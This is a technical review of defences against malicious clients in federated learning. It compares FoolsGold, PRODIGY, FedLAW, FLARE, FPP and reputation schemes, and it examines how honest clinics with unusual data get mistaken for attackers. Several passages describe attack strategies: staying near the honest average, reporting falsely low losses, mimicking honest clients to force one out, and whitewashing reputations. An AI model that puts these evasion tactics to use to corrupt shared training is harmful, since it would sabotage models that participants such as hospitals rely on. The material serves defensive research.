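FoolsGold does not need an estimate of the number of attackers, and it blocked an attack by 990 sybils against ten honest clients. It does little against a lone attacker, because that attacker looks as distinctive as an honest client with unique data. For that case, Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence such as MultiKrum.

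Honest clients are at risk when they have near-duplicates, such as clinics of one chain or hospitals that serve the same city. FoolsGold can also penalise a client that holds the data an attacker is imitating. When one attacker joined a federation training on network-intrusion records, FoolsGold mistook an honest client for the attacker's accomplice and lowered that client's weight. Pardoning reduces such errors but does not prevent them all.

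Fu and colleagues found a much larger failure when they ran FoolsGold on CIFAR-10 with ten clients and only mild heterogeneity (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.9). With no attackers, accuracy was 9.7%, against 89% for FedAvg. The researchers suggest that the honest clients' updates were so similar that FoolsGold treated them as colluding. When the task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, FoolsGold reached 51% and FedAvg 92%.

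Fung's team also tested overlapping data and reported success, even when every honest client held a uniform sample of all classes. Two differences may explain the conflict. Their clients mostly took one training step per round on a small random batch, which probably kept honest updates dissimilar. They also judged this test by the attack success rate, which was about 1% or lower, but a low rate doesn't show that the model still works. When Fu and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate against FoolsGold was 0%, but the model's accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing.

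### Three honest clinics under both assumptions

Suppose clinics A and B belong to one chain and send updates with a cosine similarity of 0.95. Clinic C is independent, and its update has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of theirs. All three are honest, hold the same number of examples and send updates of length 1.

Under FoolsGold, A and B each have a highest similarity of 0.95, and C's highest is 0.2. Pardoning leaves A and B unchanged but multiplies C's similarities by 0.2/0.95, which lowers them to 0.04. The values of $a_i$ are then 0.05 for A and B and 0.96 for C. Dividing each value by the largest gives 0.052 for A and B and 1 for C. For A and B, the formula gives ln(0.052/0.948) + 0.5 = −2.4, which the server raises to zero. C gets a weight of 1.

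The table uses a simple majority rule, in which a client's weight is inversely proportional to the sum of its squared distances from the others. It does not use residual-based reweighting because that method works parameter by parameter, so cosines alone do not determine its weights. For updates of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, which gives 0.1 between A and B and 1.6 between C and each of them. The sums are 1.7 each for A and B and 3.2 for C.

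| Rule | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Majority rule | 39.5% | 39.5% | 21% |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A harsher majority rule, such as the coordinate-wise median, can ignore C altogether. The updates (0.967, 0.158, 0.2), (0.967, −0.158, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1) have the required cosines, and their median is (0.967, 0, 0.2), the average of the chain's two updates.

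There is a reasonable case for giving the chain less than two thirds of the influence, since its second clinic adds little new information. Counting the chain as one participant would give A and B 25% each and C 50%. FoolsGold goes much further and excludes all of the chain's data, so if C were a lone saboteur, it would have complete control of the model.

FoolsGold's weights also depend on which other clients take part. If C misses a round, A and B both have $a_i = 0.05$, which is now the largest value, so both get full weight. So the chain's clinics lose influence only when a client unlike them is present.

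### Rewarding closeness while punishing uniformity

Attackers can exploit a majority rule without outnumbering honest clients. In an attack called A Little Is Enough, they compute the average of the honest updates, shift it by a small multiple of the honest updates' standard deviation, and all send the result. When honest clients' data are heterogeneous, the malicious updates can lie closer to the centre than many honest ones. But the malicious updates are identical, so the server can also look for duplicates.

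Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combine both assumptions in one score. The server needs an estimate $f$ of the number of malicious clients among the $N$ taking part. For client $k$, it sorts the squared distances to the other clients' updates, $\delta_{k,1} \le \delta_{k,2} \le \dots$, and computes a proximity score and a dissimilarity score:

$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}, \qquad s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma_k}{\lVert \mu_k \rVert}.$$

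The proximity score is high for clients whose updates are close to the others'. It excludes the $f-1$ nearest neighbours, so that colluding attackers gain nothing from being close to one another, and the $f$ farthest, which may be malicious. The dissimilarity score is computed from the updates of the client and its $f-1$ nearest neighbours, which have average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$. It is close to zero if these updates are nearly identical. The server multiplies the two scores, gives zero weight to the $f$ clients with the lowest products, and weights the rest in proportion to their products.

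Ergisi and colleagues tested PRODIGY on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious. They divided each class among the clients using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, so one client often held most of the images of a class. The table gives the accuracy in per cent when clients took ten local steps per round. Before applying the older rules, the server replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which makes those rules more robust. Centred clipping limits how far an update can lie from the previous round's combined update.

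| Rule | No attack | A Little Is Enough | Label flipping | Sign flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75 | 14 | 59 | 10 |
| Median | 77 | 12 | 58 | 68 |
| Krum | 74 | 14 | 58 | 68 |
| Centred clipping | 77 | 24 | 62 | 66 |
| PRODIGY | 75 | 66 | 63 | 61 |

PRODIGY's advantage comes mainly from the attack that relies on uniform updates, where it reached 66% and no other rule exceeded 24%. It did worse than the older rules under sign flipping, in which each attacker trains normally and then reverses its update. Those attackers have different data, so their updates are not suspiciously alike. In one such run, Ergisi's team found that an honest update was closer to a malicious one than to another honest one.

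When clients also smoothed their updates over several rounds, PRODIGY's accuracy under sign flipping dropped to 47%, while plain averaging reached 64%. With the same smoothing but no attack, PRODIGY reached 66% and plain averaging 70%. One likely reason for this second gap is that PRODIGY always excludes $f$ clients, so it excluded three honest clients out of ten in every round.

The exclusions did no measurable harm on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters where each client is a different writer. With 20 clients, $f = 6$ and no attack, PRODIGY and plain averaging both reached 88%. The writers draw largely the same characters, so the remaining clients could make up for the loss of the excluded ones, as in the Zeno test without faults.

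Combining the assumptions does not protect either kind of honest client. Suppose a federation has ten honest clinics with updates of length 1, and $f = 3$. Three of the clinics belong to a chain, and their updates have cosines of 0.95 with one another, while all other cosines are 0.2. The proximity scores are equal, but the dissimilarity score is 0.19 for the chain's clinics and at least 0.76 for the others, so PRODIGY excludes the whole chain.

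In another federation, nine clinics have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with one another, and the tenth has a cosine similarity of 0 with each of them. The tenth clinic has a higher dissimilarity score than the others (1.07 against 0.60) but a lower proximity score (0.125 against 0.31). The product of its two scores is 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the others, so PRODIGY excludes it.

The formula also fails at $f = 1$. The dissimilarity score is then computed from the client alone, so its standard deviation is zero and every client scores zero. PRODIGY needs $f$ to be at least 2 and less than half the number of clients, so it cannot be used with fewer than five clients.

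### Learning the weights along with the model

The methods above calculate weights from a fixed formula. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, treat the weights as unknowns and optimise them together with the model. Write $f_i(w)$ for the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data and $p_i$ for that client's aggregation weight. Their method, FedLAW, looks for the model and weights that solve

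$$\min_{w,\,p}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i f_i(w) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1,\quad 0 \le p_i \le t,\quad \text{at most } s \text{ of the } p_i \text{ non-zero}.$$

The cap $t$ limits any one client's share, and $s$ limits how many clients have any influence. To guard against $b$ malicious clients, the server can set $s = n - b$ and $t = 1/(n-b)$. These constraints force it to exclude exactly $b$ clients and weight the rest equally. The remaining clients' weights can differ only if $t$ is larger.

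For a fixed model, the best choice of weights would simply favour the clients with the lowest losses. An attacker could pass that test by reporting a normal loss while reversing its gradient, which is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. FedLAW therefore also considers the effect of the weights on the next model, and this takes two exchanges per round:

1. Clients send their gradients $g_i$, and the server uses the current weights to build a trial model $\tilde w$.
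2. Clients send back their losses and gradients on the trial model, and the server computes a score for each client:

$$h_i = p_i + \beta\left(\eta\, g_i \cdot \tilde g - f_i(\tilde w)\right).$$

Here $\tilde g$ is the weighted average of the gradients on the trial model, and $\eta$ and $\beta$ are the step sizes for the model and the weights. The server keeps the $s$ clients with the highest scores, adjusts their weights to satisfy the constraints, and uses them to combine the original gradients. A client scores highly if its gradient agrees with the group's and the trial model fits its data.

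By design, FedLAW penalises honest clients whose data the shared model fits poorly. Suppose clinics A, B and C start with equal weights, their gradients barely change between the two models, and the server excludes one client. The product $g_i \cdot \tilde g$ is 0.72 for A and B, which belong to the same chain, and 0.47 for C, which is independent. The server keeps C only if its loss is lower than that of A or B by more than $0.25\eta$, or 0.025 with a step size of 0.1. If C had harder cases, its loss would be higher and the server would drop it. The model would then learn nothing from C's patients, and C's loss would probably stay high in later rounds.

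The method also relies on losses that clients report themselves, so an attacker could gain weight by reporting a very low loss. Parsa and colleagues suggest filtering out clients whose losses are unusually low. This could exclude an honest clinic with easy cases, but they expect that to be rare because honest clients' losses differed little in their measurements.

Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 clients, grouped by class as in the FLTrust experiments. Under label flipping on CIFAR-10, with 60% of each class in its own group and 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy and the best competing rule reached 62.2%. With 90% of each class in its own group and attackers that reversed their gradients, FedLAW reached 59.4% and the best competing rule 56.2%. On MNIST, FedLAW led the next-best defence by 3.6 percentage points when 40% of clients reversed their gradients. Under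 the A Little Is Enough attack on CIFAR-10, it only matched the strongest alternatives.

These comparisons leave out FLTrust, FoolsGold and residual-based reweighting, although Parsa and colleagues present unequal weights for the accepted clients as FedLAW's main advance. They also chose the attackers by group, so 40% malicious clients meant four entire groups of 20 clients. As in the FLTrust experiments, no honest client was the only one of its kind. They credit FedLAW with better "representational fairness", but they measured only the model's average accuracy and how well the method detected attackers. An honest clinic unlike any other client could lose all its weight without much effect on either measure.

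## How does a client's reputation rise and fall over many rounds?

A server that scores clients on each round alone can exclude an honest clinic over one unusual batch of scans, and it keeps no record of sabotage from earlier rounds. FoolsGold partly avoids these problems by comparing the sums of clients' past updates. Other schemes keep a reputation for each client and revise it after every round.

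Averaging over rounds makes scores more reliable. Suppose an honest client's score averages 0.4, an attacker's averages 0.2, and both vary from round to round along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. The attacker scores higher in about 24% of single rounds. If the server averages 25 rounds, the attacker's average is higher in only about one in 5,000 cases. Keeping a history of scores also helps against attackers that send bad updates only now and then.

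However, averaging removes only errors that change from round to round. A children's hospital among adult hospitals has unusual patients in every round, so its score may always be low, and more rounds would then reinforce the wrong judgement.

### Three ways to update a reputation

The simplest rule is an exponential moving average. The server mixes the old reputation $T_k$ with the client's new score $s_k$:

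$$T_k \leftarrow \beta\,T_k + (1-\beta)\,s_k .$$

*Secure-CHG* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets β, the weight on the previous reputation, to 0.9, so each new round counts for 10% of the reputation and the latest seven rounds for about half. A client with a reputation of 1 that scores zero in one round falls to 0.9.

A server can also count good and bad rounds. Jøsang and Ismail proposed this rule, Beta reputation, in 2002, and *OpenCLAW-Nexus* adapts it for federated learning. Each client has a count $a$ of good rounds and a count $b$ of bad ones, both starting at 1, and its reputation is $a/(a+b)$. The system multiplies both counts by 0.95 before adding each result, so old evidence fades. A newcomer starts at 0.5, and one bad round lowers its reputation to 0.33. After 20 good rounds, a client's reputation is 0.97, and one bad round lowers it only to 0.90.

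Counting good and bad rounds also shows how much evidence a reputation rests on. Subjective logic, a related method, turns $p$ good and $n$ bad rounds into a belief of $p/(p+n+2)$, a disbelief of $n/(p+n+2)$ and an uncertainty of $2/(p+n+2)$. A client with no record and a client with ten good and ten bad rounds both have a Beta reputation of 0.5, but their uncertainties are 1 and 0.09 respectively.

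Evidence about a client's reliability takes time to build up. In a test of *OpenCLAW-Nexus* in which 20% of the nodes were unreliable, the reputation scores of honest and unreliable nodes separated only after about 50 rounds. Until then, the system did about as well as plain FedAvg. The unreliable nodes failed 40% of the time, so the counting rule alone should have left their scores near 0.6. Their scores ended below 0.40, probably because other errors lowered them too.

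The third rule moves the reputation up or down by fixed steps. *FLARE* (Younesi, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) adds 0.05 after a good round, subtracts 0.15 after a suspicious one, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. The downward step is larger so that an attacker cannot quickly win back trust by behaving well between attacks.

With these step sizes, a client that the server flags in a share $q$ of rounds gains, on average, $0.05(1-q)$ in reputation and loses $0.15q$ per round. The break-even rate is therefore $q = 0.25$. Above that rate, the reputation drifts towards zero, whether or not the client is honest. The table gives the long-run average reputation under each rule if flags occur at random, with a good round scoring 1 and a flagged round 0.

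| Share of rounds with a flag | Moving average or Beta counts | Steps of +0.05 and −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.11 |

When a client's flag rate rises from 20% to 30% of rounds, its reputation falls by a tenth of a point under the counting and averaging rules and by nearly half a point under the step rule. The step rule works well against an attacker that the server catches misbehaving in 30% of rounds, but an honest clinic with the same flag rate loses just as much. An attacker that misbehaves in only 20% of rounds keeps most of its reputation.

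### FLARE's three scores

FLARE uses three scores to judge a client. The first measures consistency. The server compares the client's update with a running average of that client's own past updates:

$$r_1 \leftarrow 0.7\,r_1 + 0.3\,\cos(\Delta_k, \bar\Delta_k).$$

Comparing a client with its own earlier updates helps an honest clinic with unusual patients, because its data are unusual in the same way each time. But an attacker who sends the same kind of bad update from the start can also score well.

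The second score, $r_2$, is lower for outliers. The server measures the distance $d$ between the client's update and the round's average update, after dividing each parameter's difference by that parameter's standard deviation. The score is 1 if $d$ is at most 2.5 and $e^{-0.5(d-2.5)}$ otherwise, so a distance of 4.5 gives 0.37. As written, $d$ grows with the size of the model. The average of $d^2$ over the round's clients equals the number of parameters, which is 431,000 for the smallest model tested, so the cutoff of 2.5 makes sense only if the server also corrects for size.

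The third score covers reliability:

$$r_3 = 0.7\,p + \frac{0.3}{1+v},$$

where $p$ is the share of recent rounds in which the client took part and $v$ is the variance of its response times.

The reputation $R$ is a weighted average of the three scores. FLARE gives more weight to a score that varies widely across clients and separates those with low reputations from the rest. It also gives more weight to scores that suit the suspected type of attack. In ordinary conditions the weights probably stay close to one third each. For example, a score with a variance of 0.04 and a separation of 0.5 enters the calculation as 0.02, which gives it a weight of 34% if the other two enter as zero.

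The server then compares the reputation with a threshold that changes from round to round:

$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4 \times \text{convergence} - 0.5 \times \text{share of suspicious clients}.$$

Clients whose reputation $R$ is at or above the threshold Θ are trusted and take part fully. Clients between Θ/2 and Θ are suspicious, and their weight is $R/\Theta$. Clients below Θ/2 are untrusted, and the server excludes them. The published algorithm simplifies this by weighting every client above Θ/2 by its reputation times its number of examples. It also caps each update at the round's median length.

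The threshold rises as the model converges, because Younesi's team expect honest updates to agree more closely then. Suppose the convergence measure runs from 0 to 1 and the server finds no suspicious clients. The server at first classes a clinic with a reputation of 0.4 as suspicious and gives it a weight of 0.8. When the threshold reaches 0.9, the cutoff is 0.45, so the server excludes the clinic even though its reputation is still 0.4.

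It is unclear how the fixed steps fit in with these scores. In the published algorithm, the server recalculates a client's reputation from the three scores each time it selects that client, and adds or subtracts the step only after combining the updates. The next recalculation overwrites the step. The break-even rate therefore applies to the step rule as Younesi and colleagues describe it in their text, not to their published algorithm.

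The algorithm as printed also raises or lowers the reputation of clients that did not train. If the exclusion cutoff is 0.25, an idle client with a reputation of 0.4 gains 0.05 per round and reaches 1 after 12 rounds, while one at 0.2 falls to zero after two.

### How well FLARE worked

Younesi and colleagues simulated 100 clients on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with ten clients training in each of 200 rounds. They also removed FLARE's components one at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 when malicious clients sent random noise.

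| Version | 5% malicious | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full FLARE | 92.2 | 90.6 | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| Without soft weighting | 83.5 | 82.4 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Without the fixed steps | 87.9 | 85.9 | 83.6 | 80.0 |
| Without the reliability score | 89.9 | 88.1 | 85.0 | 82.4 |

Soft weighting mattered most. Removing it lowered performance by 8.2 to 8.7 points whether 5% or 30% of clients were malicious. This steady loss suggests that soft weighting helped mostly by keeping honest clients that a yes-or-no rule would have excluded. If it helped mainly by limiting attackers, the loss should grow with their number.

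Removing the fixed steps lowered the results by four to five points, so the code behind them probably uses the steps in some way that the printed algorithm doesn't show.

FLARE did much worse against A Little Is Enough, the attack in which malicious clients stay close to the average honest update. With 20% malicious clients, FLARE's accuracy was 86.3% on MNIST but 29.3% on CIFAR-10 and 22.6% on SVHN. Its other scores can't compensate for this weakness, since attackers that stay near the average and act steadily also look consistent.

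The evidence on how often FLARE mislabels honest clients is harder to interpret because Younesi's team report detection F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged clients that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious clients that the server flags). On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3), the F1 score was 0.79 for label flipping and 0.29 for the A Little Is Enough attack.

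But the same table gives a score of 0.855 for CIFAR-10 with no attack. With no malicious clients there is nothing to detect, so a detection F1 would be zero or undefined. The score may instead measure how well the server recognises honest clients, in which case 0.855 would mean it accepted only 75% of them.

The figures more likely describe how well the model classifies images, because the F1 scores for the A Little Is Enough attack on the three datasets (0.863, 0.293 and 0.226) have the same digits as the accuracies above. If so, the table contains no information about false positives. A separate comparison on MNIST does cover detection, and FLARE had the highest F1 score of the eight methods under all six attacks. Younesi and colleagues list avoiding penalties for users with rare but valid data as future work.

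### Long memory with weak evidence

A long record helps only if each round's evidence is informative. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025), the server uses Bayes' rule to revise its belief that a client is malicious, based on each update's direction, length and effect on validation accuracy. Even with evidence from 50 rounds, it detected attackers barely better than chance.

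Bayes' rule compounds evidence quickly. If a malicious client is twice as likely as an honest one to send a given update, that update doubles the odds that its sender is malicious. Ten such updates multiply the odds by 1,024. This calculation is sound if the server's probabilities are right and the rounds are independent. But if an honest clinic's updates always look slightly odd for the same reason, the server counts the same mismatch as new evidence each round, and the estimated probability that the clinic is malicious approaches one.

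The trust score itself changes by multiplication:

$$\text{trust} \leftarrow \text{trust} \times (1 - 0.3A + 0.2C),$$

where $A$ measures how anomalous the update is and $C$ how useful. All clients start at 1. A client with $A = C = 0.5$ loses 5% per round, which would leave it at 0.08 after 50 rounds. A deep Q-network, a neural network that learns from trial and error which actions pay off in the long run, decides whether to raise, lower or hold each client's trust.

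Palit tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of them training per round and 20% malicious, with the attackers planting a backdoor. Palit measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the server ranks a random malicious client as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC fell from 0.73 in the first round to 0.50 in the last, while the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% to 43%. Across eleven levels of heterogeneity, the AUC stayed between 0.51 and 0.58. The simulation chose new malicious clients each round, which may have made their history less useful than it would be in a real federation.

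Early mistakes can also persist in a client's record. Che and colleagues considered attackers that behave well until they have a good reputation, then attack. By then the model has nearly finished training and all updates are small, so malicious updates are hard to tell from honest ones. Their server therefore works in two stages.

In the early stage, the server drops clients whose updates point away from the average. It then compares the remaining clients' gradients in the model's last layer and keeps a moving average of the results. It treats every client at or below the first quartile as malicious, so it drops about a quarter of these clients even when all of them are honest. The moving average also keeps the ranking stable, so the server may drop the same honest clients round after round.

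In the late stage, the server scales each client's last-layer gradient by the client's training loss and estimates what the client contributes to the combined update. Che's team reason that attackers' loss stays high because their false labels conflict with the main task. An honest clinic with difficult cases also has a high loss, and the team leave distinguishing the two to future work. As with FedLAW, an attacker could report a low loss.

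The test used CIFAR-10 with ten clients, two of which labelled dogs as cats. Over rounds 21 to 50, the attack succeeded 47.1% of the time under FedAvg, 42.0% under MultiKrum and 18.8% under Secure-CHG. Overall accuracy was 60% to 61% for all three. Without the early filter, the late-stage method let the attack succeed 67.3% of the time, worse than no defence. Che and colleagues attribute this to attackers earning high contribution scores early in training.

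### Penalties that a whole round shares

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the server can only judge a round as a whole. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (FPP; Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) describes a reputation score for this case. Before each round, some clients measure the current model's loss on their own data and report it. If the average loss is more than 25% above that of the last approved model, the server discards the previous round and restores the approved model. It then multiplies the reputation of every client that trained in the discarded round by 0.85. After a good round, it multiplies the reputation of each client that took part by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1.

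An attacker takes part in every round it spoils, whereas honest clients also take part in some good rounds. A bad round multiplies a client's reputation by 0.85 and a good round multiplies it by 1.2, so one good round slightly more than makes up for one bad one. A client's reputation falls in the long run only if more than 53% of its rounds are bad, a far more lenient threshold than FLARE's 25%.

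Assumpcao and Villas tested FPP with 12 clients, six of which trained in each round. One client was an attacker that sent noise or reversed its updates. The attacker's reputation fell to about 0.05, while the reputations of honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above.

If the server picked six of the 12 clients at random, an honest client would share 45% of its rounds with a single attacker, just below the break-even rate. With two attackers, it would share 73% of its rounds with at least one of them. Its reputation would then fall too, at least until the attackers' reputations were so low that the server rarely picked them. The method also misses attacks that raise the average loss by less than 25%, including most backdoors.

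FPP treats clients with difficult data better than Secure-CHG does. Among the clients that report a loss, the FPP server picks those with the highest losses to train, because the model can learn the most from them. An honest clinic with hard cases would therefore train more often under FPP, but would risk losing its weight under Secure-CHG.

### Newcomers, irregular clients and recovery

A client that joins late has no record, so the server has to choose a starting reputation. FPP and Palit's method start every client at 1, and FLARE starts every client at 0.5. A high starting reputation encourages whitewashing, in which a client with a bad reputation leaves and rejoins under a new identity. The attacker in FPP, whose reputation fell to 0.05, could return at 1 this way.

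In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) start newcomers at a reputation of 0, which removes this incentive but puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage. The server may discard an update without examining it, and is less likely to do so as the sender's reputation rises. If the maximum discard rate were 80%, for example, the server would discard four out of five of a newcomer's updates.

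*OpenCLAW-Nexus* takes a middle course by starting newcomers at a reputation of 0.5 and letting them train at once. For their first 100 cycles, though, they can't coordinate aggregation or vote on the most important decisions. How a system treats newcomers matters less when the server knows who its clients are, as in a federation of hospitals, since a hospital can't easily return under another name.

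Some rules also lower a client's reputation for being slow or absent. Under FLARE's reliability score, a clinic that takes part in half the rounds and has a response-time variance of 4 gets 0.41, even if its updates are excellent. A small clinic could therefore lose influence just because its network connection is poor. The score may also depend on how the server selects clients. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, even a client that is always available takes part in only 10% of rounds on average, which limits its score to about 0.37. Removing the reliability score lowered FLARE's accuracy by only two to four points, so a federation with unreliable connections might do better without it.

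Domingo-Ferrer's team let inactive clients' reputations fade for a different reason, which is to discourage clients from earning a high reputation and then relying on it after they stop contributing. Whenever any reputation exceeds 1, the system divides all of them by the largest, so inactive clients gradually fall behind. But a hospital that drops out for a few months to replace its scanners falls behind too.

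Recovery is hardest when the server also uses reputation to decide who trains, because a client that doesn't train cannot improve its record. In FPP's 12-client test, suppose an honest client had fallen to 0.05 while the others were at 1. In the first stage of selection, the server draws nine clients, favouring those with higher reputations, so this client would at first get through in about 8% of rounds. It would need 17 good rounds to return to 1, which would take about 80 rounds even if it trained every time it passed the first stage. Under FLARE's printed algorithm, the same client would fare worse because it would lose another 0.15 in every round it sat out.

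A server can let clients with low reputations recover. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues advise keeping some chance of examining updates even from clients whose reputation is zero. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus*, reputation makes up 30% of the score that decides who trains, and the rest depends on hardware, spare capacity and network delay. With 20% of nodes unreliable, 91.9% of rounds succeeded under this rule, against 71.8% when the system picked nodes at random. Giving reputation a larger share lowered the success rate, which the developers attribute to excessive penalties for newcomers.

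Letting a client train again helps if it is honest and its reputation fell because of bad luck or a temporary fault. It does little for a clinic whose patients differ from those at other clinics, because its next update will probably look just as odd as the last.

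## Why can an honest client with unusual data look like an attacker?

Trust scores depend on the angles and distances between updates, and the mix of labels in a client's data can by itself make its update point in a different direction from other clients' updates. An untrained classifier is the simplest example, because its first updates can be worked out with a short calculation.

### Honest updates that point away from each other

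Suppose a classifier sorts images into $K$ classes and starts by giving each class the probability $1/K$. It has one output bias per class, which raises or lowers that class's score by the same amount for every image. Training on an image with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, changes each class's bias in proportion to the correct probability (1 for the image's own class, 0 for the rest) minus the predicted one. A client that holds only images of class $a$ therefore sends a bias update $u_a$ with $1 - 1/K$ in position $a$ and $-1/K$ everywhere else.

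Let another honest client hold only class $b$. In the dot product of the two updates, positions $a$ and $b$ each contribute $-\frac{1}{K}\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)$, and the other $K-2$ positions each contribute $1/K^2$. The total is $-1/K$. Each update has a squared length of $1 - 1/K$, so

$$\cos(u_a, u_b) = \frac{-1/K}{1 - 1/K} = -\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

With two classes the cosine is −1, so two honest clients send exactly opposite updates. With ten classes it is −1/9, or about −0.11.

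Suppose a server uses one of these clients as its reference and, like FLTrust, raises negative scores to zero. With ten honest clients that each hold a different class, the other nine all score −1/9 and lose their influence. A saboteur that holds class $b$ and reverses its update would score +1/9 and keep its influence.

The average of the other clients' updates is not a better reference. The $K$ updates sum to zero, so this average points exactly opposite to $u_a$. Every honest client therefore has a cosine of −1 with the average of the rest, and a client that reverses its update has a cosine of +1.

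A root dataset with several classes gives a similar result. If a share $q_c$ of its images belongs to class $c$, the dot product between its bias update and that of a client holding only class $c$ is $q_c - 1/K$. The client passes only if more than $1/K$ of the root images belong to class $c$. With ten classes and 100 root images, that means at least 11 images.

Real updates also include the network's weights. In the output layer, if the model still gives every class the probability $1/K$, the cosine between the two clients' weight updates is $-1/(K-1)$ times the cosine between the average inputs to that layer. In many networks these inputs are never negative, so the cosine between the updates cannot be positive. In earlier layers, both clients may be learning to detect similar edges or shapes, which can make the cosine between their whole updates positive. The calculation is therefore an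 extreme case, but it is consistent with what Cao's team found, that some honest clients' updates pointed away from the server's update even on handwritten digits.

*BOBA* (2022) describes honest gradients under label skew, where clients hold different mixtures of classes, as lying near a simplex, a shape with one corner per class (a triangle for three classes). Gradients from clients with balanced data lie near the centre, and those from clients with a single class lie near the corners. A rule that selects a central update therefore favours honest clients with balanced data over honest clients with a single class.

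Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, tested robust aggregation rules with 20 honest clients and no attackers. They split MNIST by class and made some classes much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the coordinate-wise median 80.4%. They report that the models trained with the robust rules learned only the two or three largest classes.

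### Two federations that send the same messages

An honest client and an attacker can send identical updates, so a better measure of similarity would not solve the problem. Suppose seven clients each send the number 0 and three send 1. If all ten are honest, the right result is their average, 0.3, but if the three who sent 1 are attackers, it is 0, the average of the other seven.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must give the same result $v$. Its error is $|v - 0.3|$ if the three clients are honest and $|v|$ if they are attackers. These two errors add up to at least 0.3, so one of them is at least 0.15.

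| Rule | Result | Error if the three are honest | Error if the three are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Median | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Count each of the three as 0.41 of a client | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Soft weighting gives the smallest worst-case error here, but it always produces some error. Choosing between the rules at random doesn't help either, because the average errors still add up to at least 0.3.

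Knowing the number of attackers makes the problem worse. Suppose three of ten clients send 1, the other seven send 0, and exactly three clients are malicious. If the attackers are the three that sent 1, the honest average is 0. If they are three of the seven that sent 0, the honest average is 3/7, or about 0.43. Any rule for estimating the honest average will therefore be wrong by at least 0.21 in one of the two cases.

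To tell whether the three clients are honest, the server needs evidence from outside the updates. A root dataset would provide it if it included cases like theirs, though a skewed one can mislead the server, as the FLTrust experiments showed. An auditor could also visit the three clients and check their records. A reliable limit on how much honest clients differ would be enough too. If honest values never lie more than 0.5 apart and most clients are honest, the three must be attackers. Knowing the maximum number of attackers helps a little. If at most three clients are malicious and four send 1, at least one of the four is honest, but the server still cannot tell which.

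An attacker can copy an honest client instead of inventing unusual data, which Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack. In their test, five of 25 clients all sent the same honest client's update. When the honest clients' data were split by class, Krum reached 37% accuracy and the median 64%, compared with 90% and 91% under the same attack with IID data. Plain averaging reached 93% in both settings. Every update the server received was genuine, so the harm came entirely from counting one client six times.

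FoolsGold penalises clients that send near-duplicate updates. If an attacker's clients copied an honest clinic's updates, FoolsGold would usually remove the clinic's weight along with theirs, so an attacker could use it to force a chosen clinic out of the federation.

### How much honest disagreement costs

Karimireddy's team turned the argument about identical messages into a theorem. It needs a measure of how much honest clients differ. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of honest clients, $L_i(w)$ for the loss of model $w$ on client $i$'s data, and $L_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the average loss over the honest clients. Gradient dissimilarity is the spread of the honest clients' gradients around their average, and the usual assumption limits it at every possible model:

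$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{H}} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 \le G^2 .$$

$G$ can be zero if all honest clients have the same loss, but unusual clients raise it. In the example with ten numbers, let each client's loss be half the squared distance to the number it sent. If all ten clients are honest, the spread is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 at every model, so $G^2$ must be at least 0.21.

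Let $f$ of the $n$ clients be malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training method, there are federations in which the finished model satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla L_{\mathcal{H}}(w)\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 .$$

At the best model for the honest clients, the average gradient is zero, so the right-hand side is an error floor that further training cannot remove. The floor doubles if either the share of malicious clients or $G^2$ doubles. For the ten-number example, the proof uses the limit $G^2 = 0.3$, which is slightly higher than necessary. The floor is then 0.3 × 0.3 / 4 = 0.0225, the square of the error of 0.15.

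Karimireddy's team also proved that a server can reach an error of the same order as the error floor by combining a robust rule with momentum. Their bucketing method, which averages small random groups of updates before applying the robust rule, lets several older rules reach that order of error too.

### When the honest majority has nothing to say

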